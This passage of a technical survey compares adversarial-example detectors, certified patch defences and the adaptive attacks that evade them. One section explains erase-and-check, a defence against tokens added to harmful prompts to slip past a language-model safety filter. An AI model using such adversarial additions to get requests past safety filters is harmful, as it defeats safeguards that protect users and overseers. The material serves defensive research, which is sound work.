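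With a vision transformer on ImageNet and a 2% patch, CertMask has a reported clean accuracy of 84.5% and a reported certified accuracy of 75.5%, which is 13 points higher than PatchCleanser's. Its theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the rule for choosing a label is safe, and an attack can in principle break that rule. Suppose six masks hide the patch on a picture of a dog, and the six masked copies are labelled "dog". If a seventh mask hides most of the patch and its copy is also labelled "dog", no class appears exactly six times. CertMask then returns the most common label, which may be the attacker's.

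The 75.5% figure is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues found for detection alone with the same type of network. Using the same masks six times also gave the same accuracies as using them once, even though a single copy with a different label isn't enough to determine which label is correct. The simplest explanation is that the 75.5% measures agreement under single masks, which would support certified detection but not certified recovery.

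The speed advantage is also uncertain. Lyu and colleagues point out that the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of the number of masks. But by their formula, a 48-pixel mask, a 32-pixel patch and sixfold coverage require 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser usually needs 36 runs for a clean image, and even if it tries every pair of its 36 masks, it produces only 666 different masked copies.

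### MRCert: certifying an image that already has a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to clean images in a test set. A deployed system receives images that may already carry a patch, and a user may want a guarantee for a particular image's label. PatchCleanser's test can't provide one after a successful attack, because the copy that hides the patch has a different label from the unmasked image.

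*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using up to four masks at once. Suppose the system can show that its answer is the same for every image that differs from the input by one patch. If the input is a patched image, the clean original is one of those images, so the system gives both the same answer.

For an input with a patch, MRCert looks for one mask after which the label stays the same no matter which three further masks are added. If the first mask hides the patch, only clean parts of the image remain visible. The further masks are needed because an image that differs from the input by one patch can contain two patches, the attacker's and a new one.

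Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which a 16-pixel patch had fooled the undefended classifier, and for 24.8% when the patch was 32 pixels. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, can't certify any such image, so it scored zero in both tests.

This ability reduces the ordinary recovery guarantee. On clean ImageNet images with a 32-pixel patch, MRCert's certified accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE, while their clean accuracies were 81.3% and 81.4%. Only 15.6% of clean images had the full guarantee, under which every patched version gets both the right label and its own certificate. The certificate also assumes that the classifier labels the original image correctly. If it doesn't, MRCert could certify a wrong label.

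### Detecting patches without a proof

Some detectors look for the patch instead of masking every possible position. In *SentiNet* (2018), Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino use the network's gradients to find the region that most supports the predicted label. They paste that region onto clean images and count how often the network then predicts the same label. They also paste a harmless pattern of the same shape, to check whether the region changes labels only because it covers objects in the clean images. A patch designed to work on many images should change the label of most of them, while an ordinary part of an object should do so less often.

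TaintRadar, described earlier, also relies on gradients, but it covers the suspicious region instead of pasting it elsewhere. Its false positive rate is 6% in scene classification, compared with 24% for the agreement rule on ImageNet, but these rates don't show which detector is better because the tasks and attacks differ. A certificate applies to every patch within the size limit, while TaintRadar's detection rate applies only to the attacks tested.

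Neither detector needs the exact patch size, which is an advantage over a covering set. But both test the wrong part of the image if the gradients point to the wrong region. A covering set avoids this problem because its masks cover every possible patch position.

### Deleting tokens from a prompt

The same logic works for text when an attacker adds tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) considers harmful requests with tokens added to get them past a safety filter. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes possible additions and runs the filter on each version of the text that remains. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags the full text or any of these shorter versions.

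Suppose the attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a request. The defender deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. One of the resulting texts is the original request, so the method rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter would have flagged that request on its own. Masking an image patch leaves a gap, but deleting the added tokens leaves the whole request, so the filter doesn't have to detect harmful requests with parts missing.

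The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, the method checks the full prompt and 20 shortened versions, for a total of 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, a prompt that is 100 tokens long after the insertion needs about 1,800 checks. If the added tokens can be scattered through a prompt of that length, allowing for just three of them takes more than 166,000 checks. More checks also create more chances for a false alarm, because the method rejects a harmless prompt if the filter wrongly flags any shortened version. The guarantee covers only added tokens, because deleting a replacement doesn't restore the original word.

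## How masking compares with other detection approaches

Masking is one way to check a suspicious image. Other detectors change all of its pixels slightly, reconstruct it with another network, or examine the classifier's internal values without changing the image. Several of these need only one classifier run, so a masking detector that needs hundreds must catch more attacks, or attacks that the others miss, to justify the extra computation.

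### Changing the whole image

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi published in 2018, is the closest relative of masking. It simplifies the whole image, for instance by allowing fewer values per colour or by smoothing, and compares the classifier's probabilities before and after. If $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $q_j$ is one of the simplifications, the score is

$$s(x) = \max_j \| f(x) - f(q_j(x)) \|_1 .$$

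This is twice the distance $d_i$ defined earlier for masked copies, with a maximum instead of the average. An image is therefore flagged even if only one simplification changes the model's output a lot.

Reducing the number of colour values erases a perturbation in some pixels and enlarges it in others. With 3 bits per colour, each value from 0 to 255 rounds to one of eight levels about 36 apart. A change from 190 to 198 disappears because both values round to 182, but a change from 198 to 206 grows from 8 to 37 because 206 rounds to 219. If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 8 vanishes in about 78% of pixels and grows in the rest, so the average shift is still 8. The rounding mainly scrambles the pattern of the perturbation. Median smoothing, by contrast, can remove an isolated altered pixel completely.

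MagNet, which Meng and Chen published in 2017, uses an autoencoder $A$, a network trained to reproduce clean images. It has two scores:

$$E(x) = \|x - A(x)\|_p, \qquad D(x) = \mathrm{JS}\big(f(x),\, f(A(x))\big).$$

$E$ is the reconstruction error, here measured over the whole image. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. $D$ measures how much the classifier's output changes when the autoencoder reconstructs the image. Themis makes a similar comparison after inpainting. MagNet divides the logits by a constant before computing $D$ so that differences between very confident predictions remain detectable.

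### Examining the hidden layers

A hidden layer turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called its features. An attack that makes the classifier label a cat as a dog may still produce features that are rare among real images of dogs.

The density detector of Feinman and colleagues, from 2017, tests this directly. It compares $h(x)$ with the features of $N$ training images $x_i$ that belong to the predicted class:

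$$K(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(x_i)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The width $\sigma$ determines how close a training image must be to count toward the density. A low density suggests that the input may be adversarial. The detector combines the density with a second signal, the variance of the predictions over repeated runs with dropout.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues proposed for detection in 2018, looks at how the distances to neighbouring points are distributed. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, gives the estimate as

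$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1},$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from the image's features to those of its $i$-th nearest neighbour. If four neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. The second pattern is typical of a space with many dimensions, where most of the volume of a ball is near its surface. Ma and colleagues found higher values for adversarial images and explained that the perturbation moves them off the low-dimensional surface on which clean images lie.

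The Mahalanobis detector, from Lee and colleagues in 2018, summarises each class by its average features $\mu_c$ and assumes that all classes have the same spread, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its score is

$$M(x) = \max_c\, -\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

A low score suggests that an image is adversarial. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the distance depend on direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image 5 units from the class average along the first feature scores −25, while an image 5 units away along the second scores −0.25. Both LID and the Mahalanobis detector usually compute a score in several layers and combine the scores with a regression trained on clean and adversarial images.

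NIC (neural-network invariant checking), from 2019, tests whether neighbouring layers are consistent. A small added classifier turns the features of layer $l$ into class probabilities $p_l(x)$. A one-class support vector machine, a model that learns the region occupied by clean examples, then scores each pair of neighbouring layers:

$$s_l(x) = -g_l\big(p_l(x),\, p_{l+1}(x)\big).$$

$g_l$ is positive inside the clean region and negative outside it. If one layer's features still support "cat" and the next layer's support "dog", the pair may fall outside the clean region. Similar models check the feature values in each layer. All of these models need only clean images for training.

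### ML-LOO against the hidden-layer detectors

Yang and colleagues ran the density detector, LID and the Mahalanobis detector on the same CIFAR-10 images as ML-LOO. Each cell in the table gives the share of adversarial images caught at a false positive rate of 1%, first for the 20-layer ResNet and then for DenseNet.

| Attack | Density | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1% / 6% | 55% / 30% | 57% / 48% | 86% / 33% |
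| DeepFool | 1% / 3% | 57% / 34% | 60% / 51% | 89% / 24% |
| Boundary Attack | 3% / 5% | 64% / 58% | 60% / 62% | 92% / 31% |
| JSMA | 1% / 4% | 49% / 14% | 45% / 41% | 46% / 12% |
| PGD | 54% / 69% | 52% / 51% | 41% / 3% | 96% / 99% |
| FGSM | 4% / 17% | 29% / 4% | 4% / 0% | 82% / 99% |

On ResNet, ML-LOO leads on every attack except JSMA, where LID is slightly ahead. On DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector leads on four of the six attacks and needs only one classifier run, compared with 3,073 for ML-LOO. ML-LOO is far ahead only on PGD and FGSM.

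The ranking of the methods also depends on the false positive rate. At a rate of 10%, ML-LOO detects the most Carlini–Wagner examples on DenseNet, catching 98% compared with 94% for Mahalanobis and 91% for LID. On the ResNet, LID and ML-LOO both catch 98% of these examples at a 5% false positive rate. The results at a 1% rate are a little uncertain because each threshold depends on only ten of the 1,000 clean images.

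ML-LOO has a clearer advantage when the attacker varies the confidence of the wrong answer. For these tests, Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on mixed-confidence examples of the same attack. The figures are AUCs on the ResNet.

| Test examples | Density | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, mixed | 0.620 | 0.649 | 0.640 | 0.840 |
| Carlini–Wagner, low confidence | 0.623 | 0.445 | 0.641 | 0.711 |
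| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 0.829 | 0.816 | 0.966 | 0.988 |
| PGD, mixed | 0.753 | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.953 |

LID's AUC on low-confidence examples was 0.990 after training on ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks. Training on mixed examples lowered it to 0.445, so the detector ranked these adversarial images slightly below clean ones. LID and the Mahalanobis detector have the same difficulty with mixed training examples as ML-LOO because all three use the same kind of regression to combine their scores.

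Much of ML-LOO's lead disappears when it is tested on an attack it wasn't trained on. On PGD, its detection rate at 5% false positives drops from 98% in the ordinary test to 48% in the transfer test. This is partly because the transfer test seems to have used a harder set of images. The density detector's results don't change with the training attack, so we can tell from them which test images Yang and colleagues used. Its four published figures for PGD in the transfer test are identical to those for mixed-strength PGD, while its figures in the ordinary PGD test match those for high-confidence PGD.

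After training on mixed PGD, ML-LOO caught 77% of the mixed-strength images and the Mahalanobis detector caught 45%. After training on Carlini–Wagner, when neither detector had seen the attack, ML-LOO caught 48% and Mahalanobis again caught 45%. For FGSM, ML-LOO caught the fewest of the four detectors, 14% against 22% for Mahalanobis, although it still had the highest AUC.

### Themis against figures from other papers

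Zuo and Zeng compare Themis with NIC, feature squeezing and LID, but they took the other three detectors' figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the detectors. The Carlini–Wagner examples have $\kappa = 0$.

| Measure | Themis | NIC | Feature squeezing | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, false positives | 0.6% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner caught | 100% | 96% | 100% | 86% |
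| CIFAR-10, DeepFool caught | 99.4% | 91% | 77% | 84% |
| ImageNet, false positives | 2.7% | 14.6% | 8.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner caught | 98.9% | 96% | 92% | 78% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool caught | 95.0% | 92% | 79% | 83% |

Themis matches or beats every competing method's detection rate with fewer false alarms, so its advantage doesn't depend on where each paper set its threshold. It may still depend on the networks, images and training. Themis was trained on examples of both attacks in the table, while NIC was trained only on clean images. The CIFAR-10 figures for Themis also come from the small convolutional network, where it had fewer false alarms than on the 32-layer ResNet.

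LID's detection rate can change a lot with the experimental set-up. In this table, it catches 86% of Carlini–Wagner and 84% of DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 4.9%. In Yang and colleagues' ResNet experiment, it caught 98% and 99% respectively, at a false positive rate of 5%. The gap between LID's two sets of results is about as large as the gap between LID and Themis.

### Newer detectors

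Rojas, in a Leiden master's thesis, adapts a method that factories use to find defective products. A "teacher" network, with the same weights as the classifier, computes features for each part of the image. Ten small "student" networks learn to reproduce those features from clean images only. On an unfamiliar image, the students' outputs should be further from the teacher's and from one another. With $T$ as the teacher's output, $S_n$ as that of student $n$, and $\bar S$ as the average over all $N$ students,

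$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|S_n - T\|_2^2, \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|S_n-\bar S\|_2^2, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e-\mu_e}{\sigma_e}+\frac{v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from clean images, and the detector averages the score over the image. Since $e$ equals $\|\bar S - T\|_2^2 + v$, the students' disagreement $v$ enters the score twice.

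Rojas compares this detector with LID, Mahalanobis and ACGAN, a 2023 detector based on a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator learns to produce realistic images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. ACGAN's discriminator also predicts the class. The score is

$$S(x,y) = \log D(x) + \log C(y \mid x),$$

where $D(x)$ is the estimated probability that the image is real, and $C(y \mid x)$ is the discriminator's probability for the label $y$ that the original classifier chose. Low values are suspicious, so the detector partly works as a second opinion on the label.

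The thesis reports the area under the detection curve for false positive rates up to 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over that range. Random guessing would average 10%. These are the averages against PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | ACGAN | LID | Mahalanobis | Student–teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
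| MNIST | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | 68% | 34% | 78% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 35% | 84% | 44% |
| ImageNet | not tested | 27% | 77% | 12% |

The perfect results on MNIST are for attacks that almost never worked, since the classifier still labelled 99% of the perturbed digits correctly. On SVHN, where the attack worked, the student–teacher detector was the best of the four, but on ImageNet it was barely better than chance. Rojas suggests that varied photographs are harder for the students because they have to model the whole mapping from image to features, while LID and Mahalanobis model only the features. Larger students might do better, but the thesis doesn't test them on ImageNet.

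The student–teacher score is most useful against large changes. On CIFAR-10, its average detection rate rose from 23% at a PGD limit of 4/255 to 100% at 64/255, while ACGAN's fell from 77% to 55%. When PGD instead limited the Euclidean distance to 0.5, the classifier's accuracy fell to 8%, yet the student–teacher detector averaged only 20%, compared with 41% for Mahalanobis and 74% for ACGAN. Themis and ML-LOO did well on attacks that keep the Euclidean distance small, so a masking detector might complement the student–teacher detector, but the thesis's comparison doesn't include a masking detector.

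Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compare an image's neighbours in two spaces. One is the classifier's feature space. To build the other, they scale each pixel value to a whole number and move it to the prime just below or just above, according to a secret bit for that pixel. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. They then compare the two sets of neighbours with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance:

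$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(d_Z(z_i,z_k)-d_P(p_j,p_l)\big)^2\,\gamma_{ij}\,\gamma_{kl}.$$

The weights $\gamma$ match the points $z$ in one space with the points $p$ in the other. The distance is small if the two sets are arranged similarly within their own spaces, even though the spaces differ. The detector computes this distance for positions and for class labels, along with a divergence between the class labels. It computes these three values for near neighbours and again for class-wide centres, and an SVM classifies the resulting six numbers.

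On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the detector's accuracy was well above that of the older rivals.

| Attack | Prime quantisation | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.0% | 73.6% | 86.0% | 56.7% |
| PGD | 97.8% | 91.3% | 74.4% | 81.0% |
| FGSM | 98.0% | 73.8% | 60.9% | 44.7% |
| Patch | 98.0% | 86.4% | 67.8% | 57.3% |
| A few changed pixels | 97.0% | 51.7% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

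MagNet's weak result on Carlini–Wagner fits the results for masked autoencoders, whose reconstruction error also missed faint perturbations. The other rivals scored lower in this comparison than in other studies. Mahalanobis caught 95% of Carlini–Wagner examples at 5% false positives in Yang and colleagues' ResNet test, a balanced accuracy of 95% compared with 74% here. Feature squeezing's figures in Zuo and Zeng's table give a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 86% here. A more recent rival, which tests each image with several perturbations, came much closer to prime quantisation, with F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.96 on six attacks against ResNet-18, compared with 0.95 to 0.98.

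The word "provable" in the title refers to a lower bound on the gap between clean and adversarial distances. Kaul and colleagues define this guaranteed gap as the largest of two computed bounds and zero, so the theorem guarantees a gap only when at least one bound is positive. The theorem also relies on assumptions about how the classifier's features respond to small changes. A covering mask set gives a stronger kind of guarantee, because a tester can check whether its condition holds for each image.

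Some detectors don't use the classifier. SpectralDefense applies a Fourier transform, which breaks the image into waves of different frequencies, and trains a logistic regression on the strengths of the waves, $|\mathcal{F}(x)|$, or on their phases. According to *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026), the versions that examine only the image generally did better than LID and Mahalanobis. Natural detail in an image can make attacks harder to detect this way. In that paper, a network also enlarges the image before classification, and the detector has to distinguish the fine detail it adds from the attack.

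Random noise can also replace masks. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds noise to medical scans and measures how the prediction changes. This method was more accurate than the Mahalanobis detector on all three networks tested, with fewer false positives. But the Mahalanobis detector still does better than other methods in some settings. On CIFAR-100, it detected Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks better than the detector in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026), which also uses hidden-layer features.

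### How training data changes the ranking

LID and the Mahalanobis detector normally learn from adversarial examples. In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina tested both without them, replacing the usual regression with a one-class SVM fitted on about 400 clean images. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, LID had an AUC of 0.540 and Mahalanobis 0.551. With ten times as many clean images, Mahalanobis rose to 0.860, but LID did not improve (0.535).

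Their own detector reached 0.954 with the small set. It takes the features from the last hidden layer and multiplies them by $R$ random matrices, each of which reduces 512 numbers to 16. In each reduced space, it finds the class whose average is closest. If $c_r$ is the closest class in space $r$, the score is the share of spaces that agree with the most common answer:

$$a(x) = \max_c \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}[c_r = c].$$

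The detector treats low agreement as suspicious. Like masking, it discards different information each time and checks whether the answer changes, but it does so after a single classifier run. With eight spaces, the score can take only eight values, so a defender can't tune the false positive rate finely. The detector did less well on targeted attacks, with an AUC of 0.878 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.517 for FGSM. On a set of larger photographs, its AUC for untargeted attacks was between 0.74 and 0.87.

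*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) trains LID, Mahalanobis and the newer EPS-AD only on FGSM examples. The paper's own detector uses only statistics of clean images and was over 80% accurate on every CIFAR-10 attack tested. It outperformed the other detectors most clearly on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, the attacks least like FGSM. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) also avoids training on attacks and reports almost perfect accuracy on several datasets.

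A detector trained on one attack can also catch others if the signal it relies on is general enough. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD examples, using the responses of models that match images with text. The detector also performs well on Carlini–Wagner and three other attacks that were not used in training.

### What each detector needs

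The table lists the practical requirements. The run counts include the ordinary run that produces the label, and the masking counts are for CIFAR-10 except in the row on covering masks. The attack column describes published tests against attackers who target only the classifier, except in the covering-mask row, where it describes a guarantee that applies to any attacker within the patch limit.

| Detector | Classifier runs | Adversarial training data | Hidden layers | Attacks covered | Guarantee |
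|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWM-AED, 7-pixel mask, stride 1 | 677 | no | no | good on JSMA and DeepFool, weak on BIM | none |
| ML-LOO | 3,073 | yes | yes | broad if trained on the attack | none |
| Themis | 12 | yes | no | small Euclidean changes | none |
| ViTGuard | 2, plus autoencoder | only to choose a layer | yes | whole-image and patch attacks | none |
| PASA | 2, plus attribution maps | only to choose the noise | gradients only | large perturbations | none |
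| Covering masks, 36 positions | 37 | no | no | one patch of limited size | yes, for certified images |
| Feature squeezing | 1, plus 1 per simplification | no | no | good on Carlini–Wagner, uneven elsewhere | none |
| MagNet | 2, plus autoencoder | no | no | best on PGD | none |
| Density and dropout | 1, plus dropout runs | yes | yes | some PGD, few others | none |
| LID | 1 | yes | yes | broad on CIFAR-10, uneven on larger datasets | none |
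| Mahalanobis | 1 | yes | yes | broad, weaker on mixed confidence | none |
| NIC | 1 | no | yes | Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool | none |
| Random subspaces | 1 | no | yes | mainly untargeted attacks | none |
| Student–teacher | 1, plus teacher and 10 students | only to choose weights | yes | large perturbations | none |
| ACGAN | 1, plus discriminator | no | no | small perturbations on photographs | none |
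| Prime quantisation | 1 | yes | yes | broad, including patches | only under its assumptions |
| Image spectrum | 1 | yes | no | FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and others | none |

Mahalanobis is a sensible first choice for a defender who can read the hidden layers and has examples of likely attacks, because it has done reasonably well in several independent comparisons and needs only one run. If the defender can't read the hidden layers, feature squeezing and Themis are more practical. Of the methods compared here, only covering masks give a checkable guarantee for individual images, and that guarantee holds only against patches.

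### Why SWM-AED can't be ranked

Li and colleagues didn't run any rival detector on their images, and they didn't test the Carlini–Wagner attack, for which nearly every other detector has results. The comparison is therefore limited to the few attacks that appear in both their experiments and Yang and colleagues' ResNet tests.

| Attack | SWM-AED | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
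| JSMA | 97% at 5% false positives | 98% at 5% | 87% at 5% | 82% at 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% at 15% | 99% at 10% | 96% at 10% | 99% at 10% |
| PGD | 75% at 23% | 91% at 10% | 91% at 10% | 98% at 10% |

In the table, SWM-AED scores close to LID on JSMA and below all three rivals on the other two attacks. But some test conditions favoured the rivals and others favoured SWM-AED. The rivals were trained on 1,000 examples of each attack, and the classifier had labelled all their clean test images correctly. SWM-AED had no such training, and Li and colleagues drew its clean images at random, so some were probably misclassified and more likely to cause false alarms. However, they chose its threshold separately for each attack after seeing the results. The networks also differed, and the attacks may have differed in strength. The published figures are not enough to correct for these differences.

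A fair test would use one frozen classifier and one set of attacked images for all detectors. The testers would publish the attack settings and keep only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. They would include Carlini–Wagner examples at several values of $\kappa$ and PGD examples at several perturbation limits, because detectors that perform similarly on weak attacks can differ greatly on strong ones. They would either compare detectors that learn from adversarial examples separately from those that use only clean images, or test all detectors on attacks that were not used to train any of them.

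The testers would set each detector's threshold on clean images kept out of the test, aiming for false positive rates of 1% and 5%. They would then measure the actual rate on a few thousand other clean images. At a rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points with 5,000 images, but a full point with the 100 images used for each of SWM-AED's results. Vashagh and Razavi-Far already use separate calibration images. The comparison should also include the entropy of the unmasked image as a detector.

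## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

Almost every detection rate reported so far comes from attacks that targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attack also targets the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the adaptive attack should come after the defender has settled every detail of the defence, so that the attacker can use all of them.

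Against such an attacker, the rate that matters is the lowest one that any allowed attack can produce. If $D(A)$ is the detection rate against attack $A$, this worst case is

$$D_{\text{worst}} = \min_{A} D(A).$$

Each attack a researcher tries gives an upper bound on $D_{\text{worst}}$, but no number of attacks gives a lower bound. If a detector catches 97%, 90% and 75% of the examples from three attacks, its detection rate against an informed attacker is at most 75% and could be zero.

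### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them. One detector, which uses the outputs of a network's hidden layers, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against Carlini–Wagner examples, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%.

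They then searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector, and measured how far these were from the originals. The table gives the average Euclidean distances.

| Detector | Dataset | To fool the classifier | To fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Network reading hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
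| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The dropout detector is the closest to masking of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked. It flags an image if the network's predictions vary too much between runs with different units randomly dropped. The detector still caught 60% of the examples from their first adaptive attack. They attributed this to the attack's objective, which varied so much in size that the search made little progress. Their second attack searched for images that a whole sample of these randomly reduced networks would misclassify, and it succeeded 98% of the time.

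The dropout detector would have looked fairly robust if testing had stopped after the first attempted attack. An adaptive attack can fail because the detector is good or because the attack is bad, and the detection rate alone doesn't show which.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout models on different parts of the data and designed their attack using only the first. On MNIST, 90% of the resulting images also fooled the second, and a 15% larger perturbation raised this to 98%.

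### Feature squeezing and combined detectors

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) separately tested two of the simplifications used in feature squeezing, colour reduction and median smoothing. They used the correctly classified images from a random sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images. With the recommended settings, they found a successful adversarial example for every image. Reducing colours to 3 bits raised the average distance between the adversarial and original images from 0.214 to 0.945, a difference still too small to see. Median smoothing didn't raise it (0.205).

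He et al. found that the full detector was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. They also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed independently. Fooling all three took hardly more distortion than fooling the strongest one. Adding a second detector to cover a masking detector's weaknesses may therefore help little against an informed attacker, even if the two catch different fixed attacks.

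An attacker may not need to know how the detector works. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that ordinary attacks got past the combined detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they used a higher confidence setting or a higher limit on the size of the changes to the images. The changes remained hard to see.

### Detectors that look for instability

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to attack it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been published with an adaptive test. They got around all thirteen, and the researchers behind twelve of them confirmed the results.

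One of the thirteen defenses adds random noise to an image and measures how the gaps between the logits shift. Its reported detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 71.4% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks that minimize the change to an image leave it unusually sensitive to noise, while PGD leaves the classifier unusually confident. To avoid both signs, they tried to create images whose logits matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The detector caught 17% of these. A version with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because more tests create more chances for a false alarm and so require looser thresholds. When the attack also accounted for the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%.

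The detector of Hu and colleagues, described earlier, tests for both clues at once. Tramèr and colleagues found images that passed both tests. These images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detection rate was 0% on both datasets.

These two results matter for masking because the small-margin explanation relies on the first of these clues, which comes from where a particular attack happens to stop. An attacker who knows the defender is looking for this clue can stop somewhere else.

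### ME-Net and the audio detector

Of the thirteen defences, ME-Net is the closest to the masking detectors, since it deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image before classifying it. Its designers had tested it with an attack that accounted for the rebuilding step but did not average over the random masks. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced that test on a version of ME-Net that rebuilds images by discarding their weakest patterns. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35%, and it fell to 15% when they averaged over 40 random masks at each step of the attack. Under the same attack, the version based on the nuclear norm had an accuracy of 13%.

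Combining ME-Net with adversarial training gave 32% accuracy under the stronger attack, while the same type of network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone. The combination probably did worse because the attack used in training was too weak to produce the worst examples.

ME-Net did have some benefit. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the masking and rebuilding and attacked the classifier alone, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and rebuilt images had apparently made the network slightly more robust, which may explain most of the accuracy that was left.

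Another of the thirteen, a detector for speech recognition, transcribes the opening of a recording and flags the recording if the result differs from the start of the full transcript. In the hardest version, the opening ends at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through the recording. The designers' adaptive attacks had a low success rate even with no limit on the distortion. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign of a faulty test, since an attacker who can change a recording without limit should always succeed. Their own attack produced the chosen transcript and passed the detector every time. The median size of the largest change rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

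### How Themis did in its own adaptive test

Zuo and Zeng also tested Themis, their erase-and-restore detector, against an informed attacker. They ran a modified Carlini–Wagner attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The attack checked after every step whether the current image passed the detector, and it restarted from a new random point up to 150 times. This took about 450 seconds per image. Of the 500 images, 21 (4.2%) evaded the detector, 17 of them within the first 50 restarts and four more in the next 100.

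Zuo and Zeng point out that a similar attack evaded feature squeezing every time, so Themis withstands this kind of search much better. But the search used the detector only to check images, not to guide it toward images that would pass. An attack that uses the detector's response to choose its next step could do better.

They give two reasons why such an attack shouldn't work. There are about $7.7 \times 10^{140}$ ways to erase 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so they consider it infeasible to compute the masks' average effect. They also argue that the inpainting step isn't differentiable, and that nobody knows how to handle both this and the randomness at once.

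The number of masks is correct, but an attacker doesn't need to try them all. Let $g(x, M)$ measure how well image $x$ does against the detector under mask $M$. The attacker wants the gradient of the average over all masks, and can estimate it from $n$ random ones:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_M[g(x,M)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x\, g(x,M_i).$$

The error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of masks sampled. It also depends on how much the result varies from mask to mask, but hardly at all on how many masks exist. For example, if an adversarial image keeps its wrong label under 90% of all masks, a sample of 40 masks estimates that share with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, whether there are a million possible masks or $10^{140}$.

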